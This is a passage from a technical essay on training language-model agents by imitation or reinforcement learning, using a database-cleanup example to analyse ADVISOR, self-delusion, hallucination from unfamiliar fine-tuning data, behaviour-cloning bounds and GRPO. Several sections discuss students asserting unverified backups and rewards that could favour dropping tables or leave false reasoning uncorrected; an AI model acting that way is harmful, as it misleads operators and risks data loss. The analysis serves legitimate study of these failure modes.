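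$$w \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + (1-w)\cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w = e^{-\alpha d}$$

where $d$ measures how far the auxiliary policy is from the demonstrator (the experiments use the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and $\alpha \ge 0$ sets how quickly the weight on imitation falls.

In the database example, before the student runs a check, the auxiliary policy gives each sentence a probability of one half, while the demonstrator is certain. This gives $d = \ln 2$ and $w = 2^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 5$, imitation gets about 3% of the weight, and the student learns almost entirely from reward. After the check, the auxiliary policy can predict the demonstrator, so $w$ is close to 1 and the student imitates.

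ADVISOR scored 1 in Poisoned Doors, the most a player can earn without knowing the good door. When the agent had to reach a given point in realistic 3D buildings, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of runs, against 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. When the agent had to find an object, ADVISOR learned much faster, but by the end of training reinforcement learning succeeded slightly more often, in 31.6% of runs, against 29.9% for ADVISOR.

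Weihs and colleagues did not test ADVISOR on language. In risk analyses, the auxiliary policy may fail to predict a sentence either because it lacks a fact or because the demonstrator could have phrased the same point in many ways. A developer who has the demonstrator's text but not its token probabilities would find it hard to tell which. ADVISOR also needs a reward, so any flaws in that reward carry over into training.

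### Changing the demonstrator

The developer can also adapt the demonstrator to the student. Messikommer and colleagues train both together and penalize the demonstrator for actions the student cannot predict. In the maze, the demonstrator gives up the short cut and walks around the outside, which the student can copy. In a drone-flying task, it learns to point the camera forward so that the student can see the obstacles, even though the demonstrator already receives their positions and doesn't need the camera. The drone demonstration therefore includes information gathering, which the database trajectories lack.

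Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, restrict what the demonstrator can use. They train two encoders, one for the demonstrator's observations and one for the student's, to produce matching representations of the same situation. The demonstrator then learns its policy from these representations. The reward cannot alter the encoders, because that would let private information leak back in. They also state that the imitation gap is zero if, given what the student observes, the demonstrator's action does not depend on anything else the demonstrator observes.

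That condition guarantees that the student can copy the behaviour, but not that the behaviour is good. A demonstrator that dropped every table without looking would satisfy it and earn −4.5. The demonstrator also has to do well under the student's restrictions, for example by running the check itself.

Both methods retrain the demonstrator, which is impossible with a human and often with a commercial model. For a language agent, the developer can take the simpler route of closing the inventory and giving the demonstrator the same context and tools as the student. A competent demonstrator would then run the check and earn 0.85, and the student could copy the whole procedure. *Racing the Clock* (2026) takes this approach with a planning program that teaches a robot to search for objects. It compares a fully informed planner with one that has to search room by room under uncertainty.

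Developers sometimes widen the knowledge gap on purpose, for instance by showing a worked solution to the model that scores the student's tokens. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) examines this practice.

### The student believes its own guess

A model trained by imitation may treat its own earlier guess as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this *self-delusion* and explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on the demonstrator's choices, without data on where the prize was, correctly learns that the demonstrator picks each box half the time and that the box it picks always holds the prize. When the model makes the choice itself, it picks a box at random but still predicts with certainty that it will find the prize.

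The error lies in how the model updates its beliefs. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ what the agent observes afterwards. If the demonstrator took the action, the action reveals something about $\theta$, and the correct update is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

If the model took the action without knowing $\theta$, the action reveals nothing about it, and the middle factor has to go:

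$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $do(a)$ marks an action the agent set itself. Behaviour cloning teaches the first formula, because every action in the training data came from the demonstrator.

In the database example, suppose the demonstrator misreads the inventory once in a hundred times. The student, starting from even odds, writes "this table has a backup" as a guess. It then finds a server log entry that is three times as likely to appear when no backup exists. The correct probability of a backup is now 25%. But if the student treats its own sentence as the demonstrator's, it multiplies the odds by 99 for the sentence and by one third for the log entry, which gives odds of 33 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

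Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot-machine problem with five arms and a demonstrator who knew which was best. A model that treated its own past choices as evidence of which arm was best tended to repeat them and often settled on the wrong arm. A model that did not treat them this way tried several arms and found the best one.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In ordinary text, the name would have come from someone who knew who the author was, so once the guess is in its context, the model continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper. They point out that a larger model trained on more of the same data would do this too, because continuing this way is the correct prediction for that data.

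Self-delusion requires a hidden fact that influences both the demonstrator's actions and what happens next. Ortega and colleagues state that without such a *confounder*, treating one's own actions as evidence does no harm. They add that the effect is negligible when the agent's observations reveal enough about the hidden fact. A student with the inventory in its context learns nothing further from its own sentence about the backup. The student that renamed a table did have the inventory, so the unfamiliar state must explain its trust in its earlier claim.

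Relabelling does help against self-delusion, and Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme close to DAgger. After enough cases in which the student claimed a backup and the demonstrator went on to write "no backup", the student learns that its own claims are not evidence that a backup exists. It still has to guess the first time, and it learns to do so by Thompson sampling. It draws a possible value of the hidden fact according to its current probability, then acts as the demonstrator would if that value were true. A wrong draw on a slot machine loses one round and the result improves the next choice, but with a database it may lead to the loss of the only copy of a table.

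### When the missing knowledge is in the weights

The demonstrator may also draw on knowledge from its own training that the student lacks. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that training on answers like these causes language models to invent facts. He described a pretrained model as having a store of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to turn into answers. If the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the model knows the answer, it learns to report what it knows. If the data includes a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off and the model has never seen that title, it learns to produce a title without knowing one, even though the answer in the data is correct. A student that already knew the title would learn from the same example to report it.

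Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would make up more facts, since they know less than ChatGPT. He also thought that imitation could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that learning when to do so would require reinforcement learning.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument as "supervised training teaches the model to lie" and limits it to questions that the model has to answer from memory. Supervised training works well for tasks whose answer is in the supplied text, such as summaries. Goldberg also concedes that a model may simply memorise an unfamiliar answer, which is harmless. The harm comes when the model generalises from such answers and learns to give a plausible answer whenever it is asked.

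Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning that changes all of a model's weights may add the missing fact instead of teaching the model to invent one. The second was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, supervised models invented less than models further trained with reinforcement learning, although another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model.

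Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the mechanism more directly. They measured how familiar each question was to Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model, by checking how well it answered before fine-tuning. They then changed only the answers attached to the unfamiliar training questions. They hypothesised that when a model has nothing to connect unfamiliar questions with their answers, it learns one "blind guess" for all of them, even though the questions are worded differently. This guess minimises the total loss on the group. In supervised training it is the average of the group's answers, as in the policy-averaging proposition.

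Two models were trained on multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second's, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models answered familiar test questions well. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over A to D, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

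A trivia experiment is closer to the database problem. One model learned the correct answer to every training question, and it gave more and more wrong answers to unfamiliar test questions. A second learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar training questions, and did the same with unfamiliar test questions. A third was trained on equally many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and it used the phrase regardless of what it knew. Examples of doubt therefore helped only when they matched the student's own ignorance. A demonstrator expresses doubt about what it doesn't know itself. To the extent that the student knows different things, copying that doubt puts it in roughly the third model's position.

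Kang and colleagues also found that training on unfamiliar examples can make a model worse at grading answers. A grader trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects, while one trained on samples from its own base model did not. Reinforcement learning with the latter produced biographies in which 64% of the stated facts were true, compared with 53% using the grader trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 47% after supervised training alone.

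*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee, 2024) tested Schulman's prediction about small models. On unseen questions, a small model trained on a larger model's data gave more wrong answers than models trained on data the small model had written itself. This fits the prediction, though data written by two models could differ in more than the knowledge behind it.

A demonstrator looks things up when it is unsure, and a student that imitates it learns to do so at the same rate. A student that knows less than the demonstrator will therefore look things up too rarely and fill the gaps with guesses. It will state them as confidently as the demonstrator states facts, so readers can't tell from its output which statements are guesses. If the student knows more, it will look things up unnecessarily.

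This problem can arise even when the student has the same facts as the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator can tell which rows a long deletion query will remove just by reading it, so it skips the trial run. A weaker student with the same query in its context can't work out which rows will be removed, but it still learns to skip the trial run.

### From facts to judgements of risk

These experiments used questions with one right answer. A risk analysis contains several kinds of statement, and the argument applies better to some than to others.

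This view almost exactly fits statements about the particular system, such as whether a table has a backup. The student has never seen the fact, and copying teaches it to assert one anyway. The problem is also easier to fix than it is for trivia. A developer can't readily list what a model's weights lack, but can compare the demonstrator's context with the student's and see that only the demonstrator had the inventory. An agent can also do better than "I don't know", since it can run a check. A student analogous to Kang and colleagues' second model would be trained to write "backup not verified" and run the check whenever its own context doesn't answer the question.

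General knowledge about what can go wrong, such as the rule that a backup on the same disk is lost with the disk, is a different case because it holds for every database. If the student has partly learned the rule, a copied trace may teach it to apply it. If not, it can learn the rule from a modest number of examples. Applying the rule to a disk layout shown in the context is then close to the text-based tasks that Goldberg exempts. Much of the useful content of a risk analysis may be general knowledge like this, which counts against any claim that traces from a better-informed writer are harmful overall.

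Whether a judgement such as "this is safe, because I can undo it" is true depends on who acts next. It can be true for a strong demonstrator but false for a weaker student who writes the same words, and checking for a backup won't settle it. Douglas and colleagues describe the reverse case, where the demonstrators are weaker than the model, in a game of three moves. One opening wins half the time whatever follows, and the other wins for certain if the player makes two more correct moves. Two thirds of the random players who won had chosen the first opening, so a model trained to imitate winners prefers it too, although it would have played the second opening perfectly. The model has learned how risky the second opening was for the players in its data. Similarly, a student that copies an expert's risk analyses learns how risky each command was for the expert.

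## Third view: imitation is enough when the student can represent the demonstrator

If the developer closes the inventory and builds the student from the same kind of neural network as the demonstrator, both have the same information and can compute the same things. The remaining worry is that the student will drift into unfamiliar states. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that under these conditions this danger is much smaller than the quadratic bound suggests. Their main assumption is realizability, meaning that the set $\Pi$ of policies available to the student contains the demonstrator's policy.

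### Counting faulty runs instead of faulty steps

The quadratic bound uses $\epsilon$, the average error per step on the demonstrator's states, which doesn't show how the errors are spread over runs. Suppose $T = 40$ and the student departs from the demonstrator in 4% of runs. If it gets all 40 steps of those runs wrong on the demonstrator's states, $\epsilon$ is 0.04 and the bound allows 64 wrong steps per run, more than a run contains. If it errs only on the first step there but never recovers when acting on its own, $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the bound allows 1.6. The true average is 1.6 in both cases, because 4% of the student's runs have 40 wrong steps each. The share of faulty runs therefore predicts the number of wrong steps better than $\epsilon$ does.

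Foster and colleagues show that ordinary behaviour cloning limits this share directly, provided it uses the logarithmic loss, as language-model training normally does. Summed over a run, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to all of the demonstrator's actions in that run. Minimising it selects the policy that makes the whole recorded runs most probable. The 0–1 loss in the older analysis counts wrong steps without regard to which run they belong to.

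Write $P_e(\tau)$ and $P_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a whole run $\tau$ under the demonstrator and the student. Their squared Hellinger distance is

$$D_H^2(P_\theta, P_e) = \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P_\theta(\tau)} - \sqrt{P_e(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

The distance is 0 when the student and the demonstrator behave identically and 2 when they have no run in common. Classical results on maximum likelihood imply that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance after $n$ demonstrations is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set.

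Now let the total cost of a run lie between 0 and $R$, and let the demonstrator be deterministic, so that it always takes the same action in the same state. Then

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + 4R \, D_H^2(P_\theta, P_e) \le J(\pi_e) + 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of steps does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, $\delta = 0.05$ and a cost of 1 for a failed task, the student fails at most 8.5 percentage points more often than the demonstrator, whether a run takes 40 steps or 400. A real network can represent vastly more than 1,000 policies, so the result is more useful for showing how the bound changes with the length of the run than for estimating its size for a language model.

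In the proof, the demonstrator acts, and in every state the student names the action it would have taken. The probability that they disagree at least once is $\rho$.

1. Runs without a disagreement cost the same under both policies, and the others differ by at most $R$. The student's extra cost is therefore at most $R\rho$.
2. If the student acts and the demonstrator names actions, $\rho$ stays the same. The probability that they agree throughout is
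$$\sum_\tau P(s_1) \prod_t \pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)\,\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$
and swapping the two policies leaves this sum unchanged.
3. When the demonstrator is deterministic, $\rho \le 4D_H^2$.

The second step replaces the point where the older proof moved from the demonstrator's states to the student's and lost a factor of $T$.

A constant error per step would still add up. A student that departs from the demonstrator with probability 0.001 at each step will do so at least once in 4% of 40-step runs and 33% of 400-step runs. The theorem implies that this student has not learned as much as it could from the longer runs. A 400-step run contains ten times as many examples as a 40-step run, so the error per step should fall accordingly if the policies are no harder to learn.

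### How the limit grows with the length of a run

Let $C = \log|\Pi|$ measure the size of the student's set of policies, and let $C_1$ be the same quantity for a single step when each step has its own policy. Foster and colleagues obtain these bounds on how much worse the student performs than the demonstrator, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Deterministic demonstrator, shared parameters | Deterministic demonstrator, separate policy per step | Random demonstrator, shared parameters |
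|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost at most $R$, however long the run | $RC/n$ | $TRC_1/n$ | $R\sqrt{C/n}$ |
| Cost of up to 1 at every step | $TC/n$ | $T^2C_1/n$ | $T\sqrt{C/n}$ |

A language model uses the same weights for every token, so its parameters are shared. A task scored only as success or failure belongs in the top row with $R = 1$, where $T$ drops out as long as $C$ does not grow with $T$. The quadratic term remains when each step has a separate policy, as in the first method Ross and Bagnell proposed.

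Most language-model demonstrators choose their words partly at random, which puts them in the last column, so halving the extra cost takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step can also add to the cost, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows with $T^2$ in the worst case. It grows only linearly in $T$ if no single action changes the expected cost of the rest of the run by much.

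Foster and colleagues also prove that, with shared parameters and realizability, no online method improves on these limits for every set of policies. This holds for DAgger even on tasks where the demonstrator can recover from any mistake. Online methods can still do better in particular cases. In one two-step task, the demonstrator's first action is very hard to copy, but any mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns the correction from a few runs, while an offline student has to learn the hard first action.

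Another constructed task contains a state that would reveal which of two policies the demonstrator follows. The demonstrator never visits it, much as the demonstrator with the inventory never runs the backup check. A learner that deliberately explores finds the state and identifies the policy almost at once, but neither behaviour cloning nor DAgger uses it.

### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

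To test the prediction about length, Foster and colleagues used a trained network as the demonstrator and gave the student the same architecture with fresh random weights, so the student could represent the demonstrator. They ran the test in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure has to walk, and in Beamrider, an Atari game where the player destroys enemies. They removed the randomness from both demonstrators, varied the run length from 50 to 500 steps, and scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator averaged 1 at every length. As length increased, the student's shortfall barely changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer runs supply more examples.

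The results were less clear-cut for text generation, where a small GPT-2 model learned to complete strings with three kinds of brackets, closing each bracket in the right order, and a second model of the same design learned from its output. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the student did worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer strings need a more complicated policy, which makes $C$ grow with $T$. A rough measure of complexity based on the size of the demonstrator's weights did rise with string length. In a simple car game, that measure and the student's shortfall both rose only mildly.

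The bracket task is probably a better guide to agents than the walking task. A walking figure makes much the same movement at step 400 as at step 40, but a late step in a database task may depend on anything that happened earlier.

### Why the theorem does not cover the inventory

When the demonstrator has the inventory open, it writes different sentences about tables that look identical to the student. No policy in $\Pi$ can do that, so the demonstrator violates realizability.

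With four such tables, a student that guesses evenly matches the demonstrator on all four in only one run in 16. The squared Hellinger distance is $2 - 2\sqrt{1/16} = 1.5$, so the theorem bounds the extra loss by $6R$. Since no policy can lose more than $R$, this bound rules nothing out, and more demonstrations do not lower it. For a single table, treating the averaged policy from the previous view as the demonstrator restores realizability. But the theorem then guarantees only that the student does about as well as that average, which is a bad policy here.

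Foster and colleagues discuss such *misspecification* only briefly. If even the best policy in $\Pi$ has an average error per step of $\epsilon_{apx}$, using a 0–1 loss can reduce the student's reward by about a further $RT\epsilon_{apx}$, which brings back the factor $T$. This factor disappears when the mismatch is measured more strictly, by comparing whole runs.

The theorem does cover a demonstrator that works without the inventory and runs the backup check itself. It is also relevant to the student that renamed a table. That student had the inventory and went wrong after a step that no demonstration contained. With enough demonstrations, such departures become rare, but one faulty run can still destroy the only copy of a table, and $R$ has to be large enough to include that loss.

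A student the same size as the demonstrator could store the title of the Han Solo film, so the assumption that it can represent the demonstrator may well be true. But it can't learn the title from demonstrations that never mention it. A much smaller student may not have the capacity to store all the knowledge in the demonstrator's weights, in which case the assumption is false.

### When the demonstrator makes random mistakes

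Foster and colleagues compare the student with the demonstrator that produced the data, including its mistakes. A developer usually wants something better than that. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask how a student can match a clean demonstrator $\pi^*$ when it only ever sees a noisy version:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

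At each step, with probability $1-\eta$, the noisy demonstrator acts as the clean one would. Otherwise it draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$. Sriraman and colleagues assume that the student can represent $\pi^*$. At first, they also assume that the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$.

Even so, they prove that in the worst case the number of demonstrations an offline learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the run, by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$ for noise rate $\eta$ and $T$ steps. For 40 steps this factor is 1.5 at 1% noise, 84 at 10% and about 12,000 at 20%. It rises with noise because, in the worst case, only runs with no noisy action show what the clean demonstrator does near the end. At 10% noise, only 1.5% of 40-step runs meet that condition.

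If the student acts and the noisy demonstrator only labels the states, a noisy label does not affect the rest of the run. Later states still carry information, and the noise averages out over repeated labels. Sriraman and colleagues give such an algorithm, called NAIL, which is related to on-policy distillation. The number of runs it needs grows with the square of $T$, which they prove is within a factor of about $T$ of the best possible. If the clean demonstrator is deterministic, the noise is not too frequent and no single wrong action is too likely, a variant works without knowing the noise, and the number of runs it needs does not depend on $T$.

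Foster and colleagues claim that online methods cannot improve on offline ones when the student can represent the demonstrator. This holds if the student only has to match the demonstrator as recorded. If the student is meant to do better than its data, online labels can remove the need for exponentially many demonstrations.

In one experiment, small language models added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate sums. With clean demonstrations, most methods worked, and supervised fine-tuning learned fastest. When each token had a 20% chance of being corrupted and everything after a corrupted token was noise, the NAIL variants reached perfect accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning and two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the demonstrator. Unlike the standard forms, NAIL has the student write its most probable tokens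 during training instead of sampling them. So the choice of on-policy method mattered as much as the choice between on-policy and off-policy data.

A second experiment used school mathematics, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model teaching a 270-million-parameter one. At the teacher's normal setting, where it solved 60% of the problems, every online method clearly beat supervised fine-tuning. The student was much smaller, so it may not have been able to represent the teacher. At a setting so random that the teacher solved none of the problems, the student learned only with one NAIL variant.

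None of this rescues a demonstrator with the inventory, whose statements about backups contain no noise to average out.

Developers can defend against noise more easily by discarding failed runs. At 1% noise, about two thirds of 40-step runs contain no noisy action. At 20%, only about one in 7,500 does, so filtering would leave almost no runs if every noisy action ruined a run.

### Off-policy training as a match for on-policy training

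Plain imitation of reasoning traces has worked well in practice. In January 2025 DeepSeek released smaller models fine-tuned on output from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, without a reinforcement-learning stage of their own. Several developers have since turned to on-policy distillation, especially for merging specialists. They train copies of one base model by reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of task, and then teach all the skills to another copy. According to Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use on-policy distillation for this merging, while MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash use supervised fine-tuning.

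Xie and colleagues compared off-policy imitation with learning from the student's own actions under controlled conditions, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of specialist teachers covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered three agent tasks (household chores in a text world, online shopping and database queries). The researchers tuned every method separately and kept only the teachers' successful runs for off-policy training. Recovery is the share of the teachers' gains over the base model that the student also achieves. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B.

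| Method | Recovery, mixed tasks | Recovery, agent tasks | Training cost in GPU-hours, mixed / agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher runs | 98.2% | 99.0% | 26 / 18 |
| The same runs, with the teacher's full token probabilities | 97.3% | 97.6% | 52 / 26 |
| Student's replies within recorded teacher histories | 96.9% | 97.8% | 161 / 356 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.9% | 99.3% | 383 / 416 |

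The differences in recovery are within the variation between training runs. No method was consistently best on the other models either, and the four methods stayed within 4.6 percentage points of each other. On-policy distillation preserved other skills slightly better, by 1.1 points on average, but training with it cost 15 to 23 times as much as supervised fine-tuning. Those ratios exclude the cost of generating the teachers' runs. Adding all of that cost to a single supervised run would reduce them to about 10 and 7.

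Earlier studies had found large advantages for on-policy distillation. Xie and colleagues repeated four of these comparisons, tuning the learning rates of both methods and filtering the supervised data. The published gaps of 5.5, 6.6, 34.3 and 6.0 points shrank to 0.5, 2.8, 2.8 and 0.1. Much of the largest drop came from rebuilding the baseline to train on every action in a run instead of only the last message. The rebuilt baseline scored 65.7 before tuning, compared with the published 28.8. In three of the four repetitions, they tuned on the same benchmarks they reported, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain.

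Filtering raised recovery by 6.5 to 7.0 points for supervised fine-tuning, which is off-policy, but by only 0.5 to 1.6 points for the two methods in which the student writes its own replies. One would expect this from Sriraman and colleagues' model, because recorded mistakes do the most harm to a student that learns from recorded runs.

Xie and colleagues' explanation rests on the shared base model. The student has the same architecture as each specialist, so it could in principle copy any one of them exactly. Let $L_{off}$ be the divergence between the teacher's and the student's token probabilities, added up over a run that the teacher writes, and $L_{on}$ a similar sum, with the divergence taken in the other direction, over a run that the student writes. They show that

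$$|\text{teacher's success rate} - \text{student's success rate}| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\min(L_{off}, L_{on})}$$

A low loss on the teacher's runs is therefore enough to keep the success rates close, even though the student will act in states produced by its own actions. For long runs, the loss per token must be very low. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points, $L_{off}$ must be no more than 0.02, which is 0.00001 per token in a run of 2,000 tokens. At 0.001 per token, the bound no longer limits the gap. The bound also assumes unfiltered data, and a student that can copy each specialist may still be unable to copy all of them at once. The bound explains how imitation can succeed, but the measured recovery is stronger evidence that it did.

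Xie and colleagues also cite *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) for the finding that, when teacher and student share a base model, a student trained by supervised fine-tuning can match a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, and the on-policy method has no clear advantage. In their own study, teacher and student worked from the same kind of context, and the benchmarks measured task success. A student could therefore score well even if its actions did not depend on its risk analyses.

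With a larger teacher, supervised fine-tuning unexpectedly taught the student the trained tasks better than on-policy distillation did, but it also lowered the student's scores on other benchmarks more. When 8-billion-parameter specialists taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student the agent tasks, supervised fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the gains and on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. The supervised student lost 14.8 points on other benchmarks, while the on-policy student lost 3.3. On the mixed tasks, recovery was 92.5% against 77.4%, and the losses were 9.2 points against 2.3.

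*Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) is less favourable to pure imitation. It reports that off-policy distillation has trouble when one student must learn several agent tasks, because the training pushes the student to cover everything the teachers do. On-policy distillation, however, needs a student that already performs reasonably well. The paper proposes imitating the teachers' runs first and then using on-policy distillation, which worked on conversational agents and text games.

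## Fourth view: the student should learn from the outcomes of its own actions

On-policy distillation lets the student write its own runs, but a teacher still scores each token. A teacher that can see the inventory would favour "this table has a backup" whenever the inventory lists a backup, even if the student was guessing. The alternative is to let the student act, check what happened, and train it on the result.

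### How a reward reaches the words of a trace

Let $R(\tau)$ be the reward for a run $\tau$, and let $V(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$ be the student's average reward. The probability $P_\theta(\tau)$ is a product of the student's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its observations. The student's weights affect only the student's own probabilities. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest is

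$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. To estimate it, a developer samples runs from the student, scores them, and makes all the tokens of each run more likely in proportion to the run's reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the estimate on average and can make it less noisy. If the constant is the average reward, runs that scored below average get a negative weight, so training makes their tokens less likely.

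Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The student attempts the same task $G$ times, often 8, and run $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

All tokens of the run share this one number, and the method limits how far each update can move a token's probability.

The policy gradient is computed on states the student reached itself, so a run that encounters a renamed table or a half-finished snapshot trains the student on that situation. The tool call also follows a risk analysis that the student wrote itself. But only text the student writes gets any weight, so reward can make a rare analysis common but can't supply one the student never produces.

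### The database payoffs under reward

With the payoffs used earlier, the student's options earn the following on tables that look identical to it.

| What the student does | Backup exists | No backup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts a backup and drops the table | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Takes a snapshot, then drops the table | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Runs the check and acts on the result | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

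Half the time, the clone of the demonstrator asserts that a backup exists, and its average reward is −1.85. Asserting this yields 2.65 less than the average and taking a snapshot yields 2.65 more, so the policy gradient makes the assertion less likely. Imitation never does this, because the demonstrator's assertions are always true.

The best option is to check for a backup, which no demonstration shows. Reward can favour checking only if the student sometimes does it. Suppose it checks in one run in 1,000. While assertions are still common, a check beats the average by 2.70, hardly more than a snapshot does, and the student takes snapshots 500 times as often, so nearly all the reinforcement goes to snapshots. Once the assertions have gone, a check beats the average by only 0.05, and its reward is 0.10 above or below its mean depending on whether a backup exists. The student needs about 16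 checks, or 16,000 runs at this rate, before the average advantage is twice its standard error. If only a quarter of the tables had backups, the advantage would be zero. Reward may well produce a student that takes a snapshot every time and never checks which tables need one.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can even stop training from suppressing guesses. Suppose each task concerns one table, so that a backup exists for all the runs in a group or for none of them, and that half the runs assert a backup while half take a snapshot. If the table has a backup, the rewards are 1 for the assertion and 0.8 for the snapshot, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If it has none, the rewards are −10 and 0.8, and the advantages are −1 and +1, so losing a table is penalised no more than taking a needless snapshot. With equally many tables of each kind, the updates cancel on average and the student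 keeps guessing. If 60% of the tables had backups, training would favour the assertion, although its average reward would be −3.4. The small advantage of checking over snapshots cancels in the same way. A developer can avoid this by leaving out the division or by putting many tables into each task.

### Limits of an outcome reward

A run of 40 turns gets a single judgment at the end. If the student handles 39 tables well and loses one, training makes the good decisions less likely along with the bad one. Supporters reply that harmless steps occur in both good and bad runs, so training's effects on them tend to cancel out over many runs, but longer runs need more samples. Developers can also give feedback during the run. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game in which a program checked each attempt and gave feedback before the next.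 With the same amount of computation, success under changed rules rose by 0.48 percentage points when the model had one attempt and by 5.99 when it had ten.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, points out that when a model is confidently wrong and most needs correction, the runs in a group often all earn the same reward and so teach it nothing. For example, a student that asserts in every run that a backup exists, and loses the table every time, gets no update from GRPO. In the study, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve on the original reasoning policy, and raising the amount of usable signal did not remove the plateau.

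Good actions may also be too rare to appear in the student's own runs. If the student makes a check in one run per 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight runs contain a check. The usual remedy is to train the student by imitation before reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues found that all their reinforcement-learning runs on the card game failed without prior supervised fine-tuning, because the original model wrote long, unstructured answers that the program could not score. But when they started from a model that had been fine-tuned too much, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under new rules. Imitating the demonstrator with the inventory carries a similar risk, because it drives the probability of a check towards zero before the student receives any reward.

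Another remedy is to give the student hints during training. *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes each hint from a stronger model's answer, keeping a short description of the solving strategy and leaving out the calculations and the result. The student attempts each mathematics problem eight times alone and four times with the hint in its prompt. GRPO trains on the unaided attempts. A second loss moves the student's unaided token probabilities towards those it has with the hint, with more weight on problems where the hint raises the success rate more. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method reached an average score of 52.1 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for fine-tuning followed by GRPO and 42.7 for fine-tuning alone. In a database task, a hint might be "before relying on a backup, look for a command that shows whether one exists." This advice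 applies to every table, so the student can learn to follow it without knowing any hidden fact.

*On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps expert imitation as an extra loss during reinforcement learning. One weight shifts the emphasis from imitation to exploration, and another varies by token, whereas ADVISOR's weight varies by state.

To learn from the loss of a table, the student has to lose one, and no company will allow that on its production database. Supporters reply that the student can make its mistakes in a sandbox, where the developers restore the data after each run. But the student then learns the sandbox's risks, and if every backup there is recent and works, it has no reason to learn that a backup can be stale or sit on the same disk as the data. The developers also have to score the damage, because a reward that measured only the space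 freed would rank dropping tables without a snapshot above everything else.

Finally, the reward does not depend on what the trace says. When the student guesses that a backup exists and happens to be right, that run earns a reward of 1, the highest available. Averaging over many tables corrects this guess because it often leads to a loss, but it does not correct a false sentence that does no damage. A student that wrote "no backup exists" about every table and always took a snapshot would earn 0.8, the same as if it wrote "backup not verified", although the first sentence is false half the time.

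Supporters of this view reply that the student writes its trace before acting, so training favours reasoning that leads to better actions. *Why2Speak* adds that reinforcement learning does not need explanations written after seeing the right answer. But this training consistently shapes only the sentences that influence the action, so a reader still can't rely on the others.

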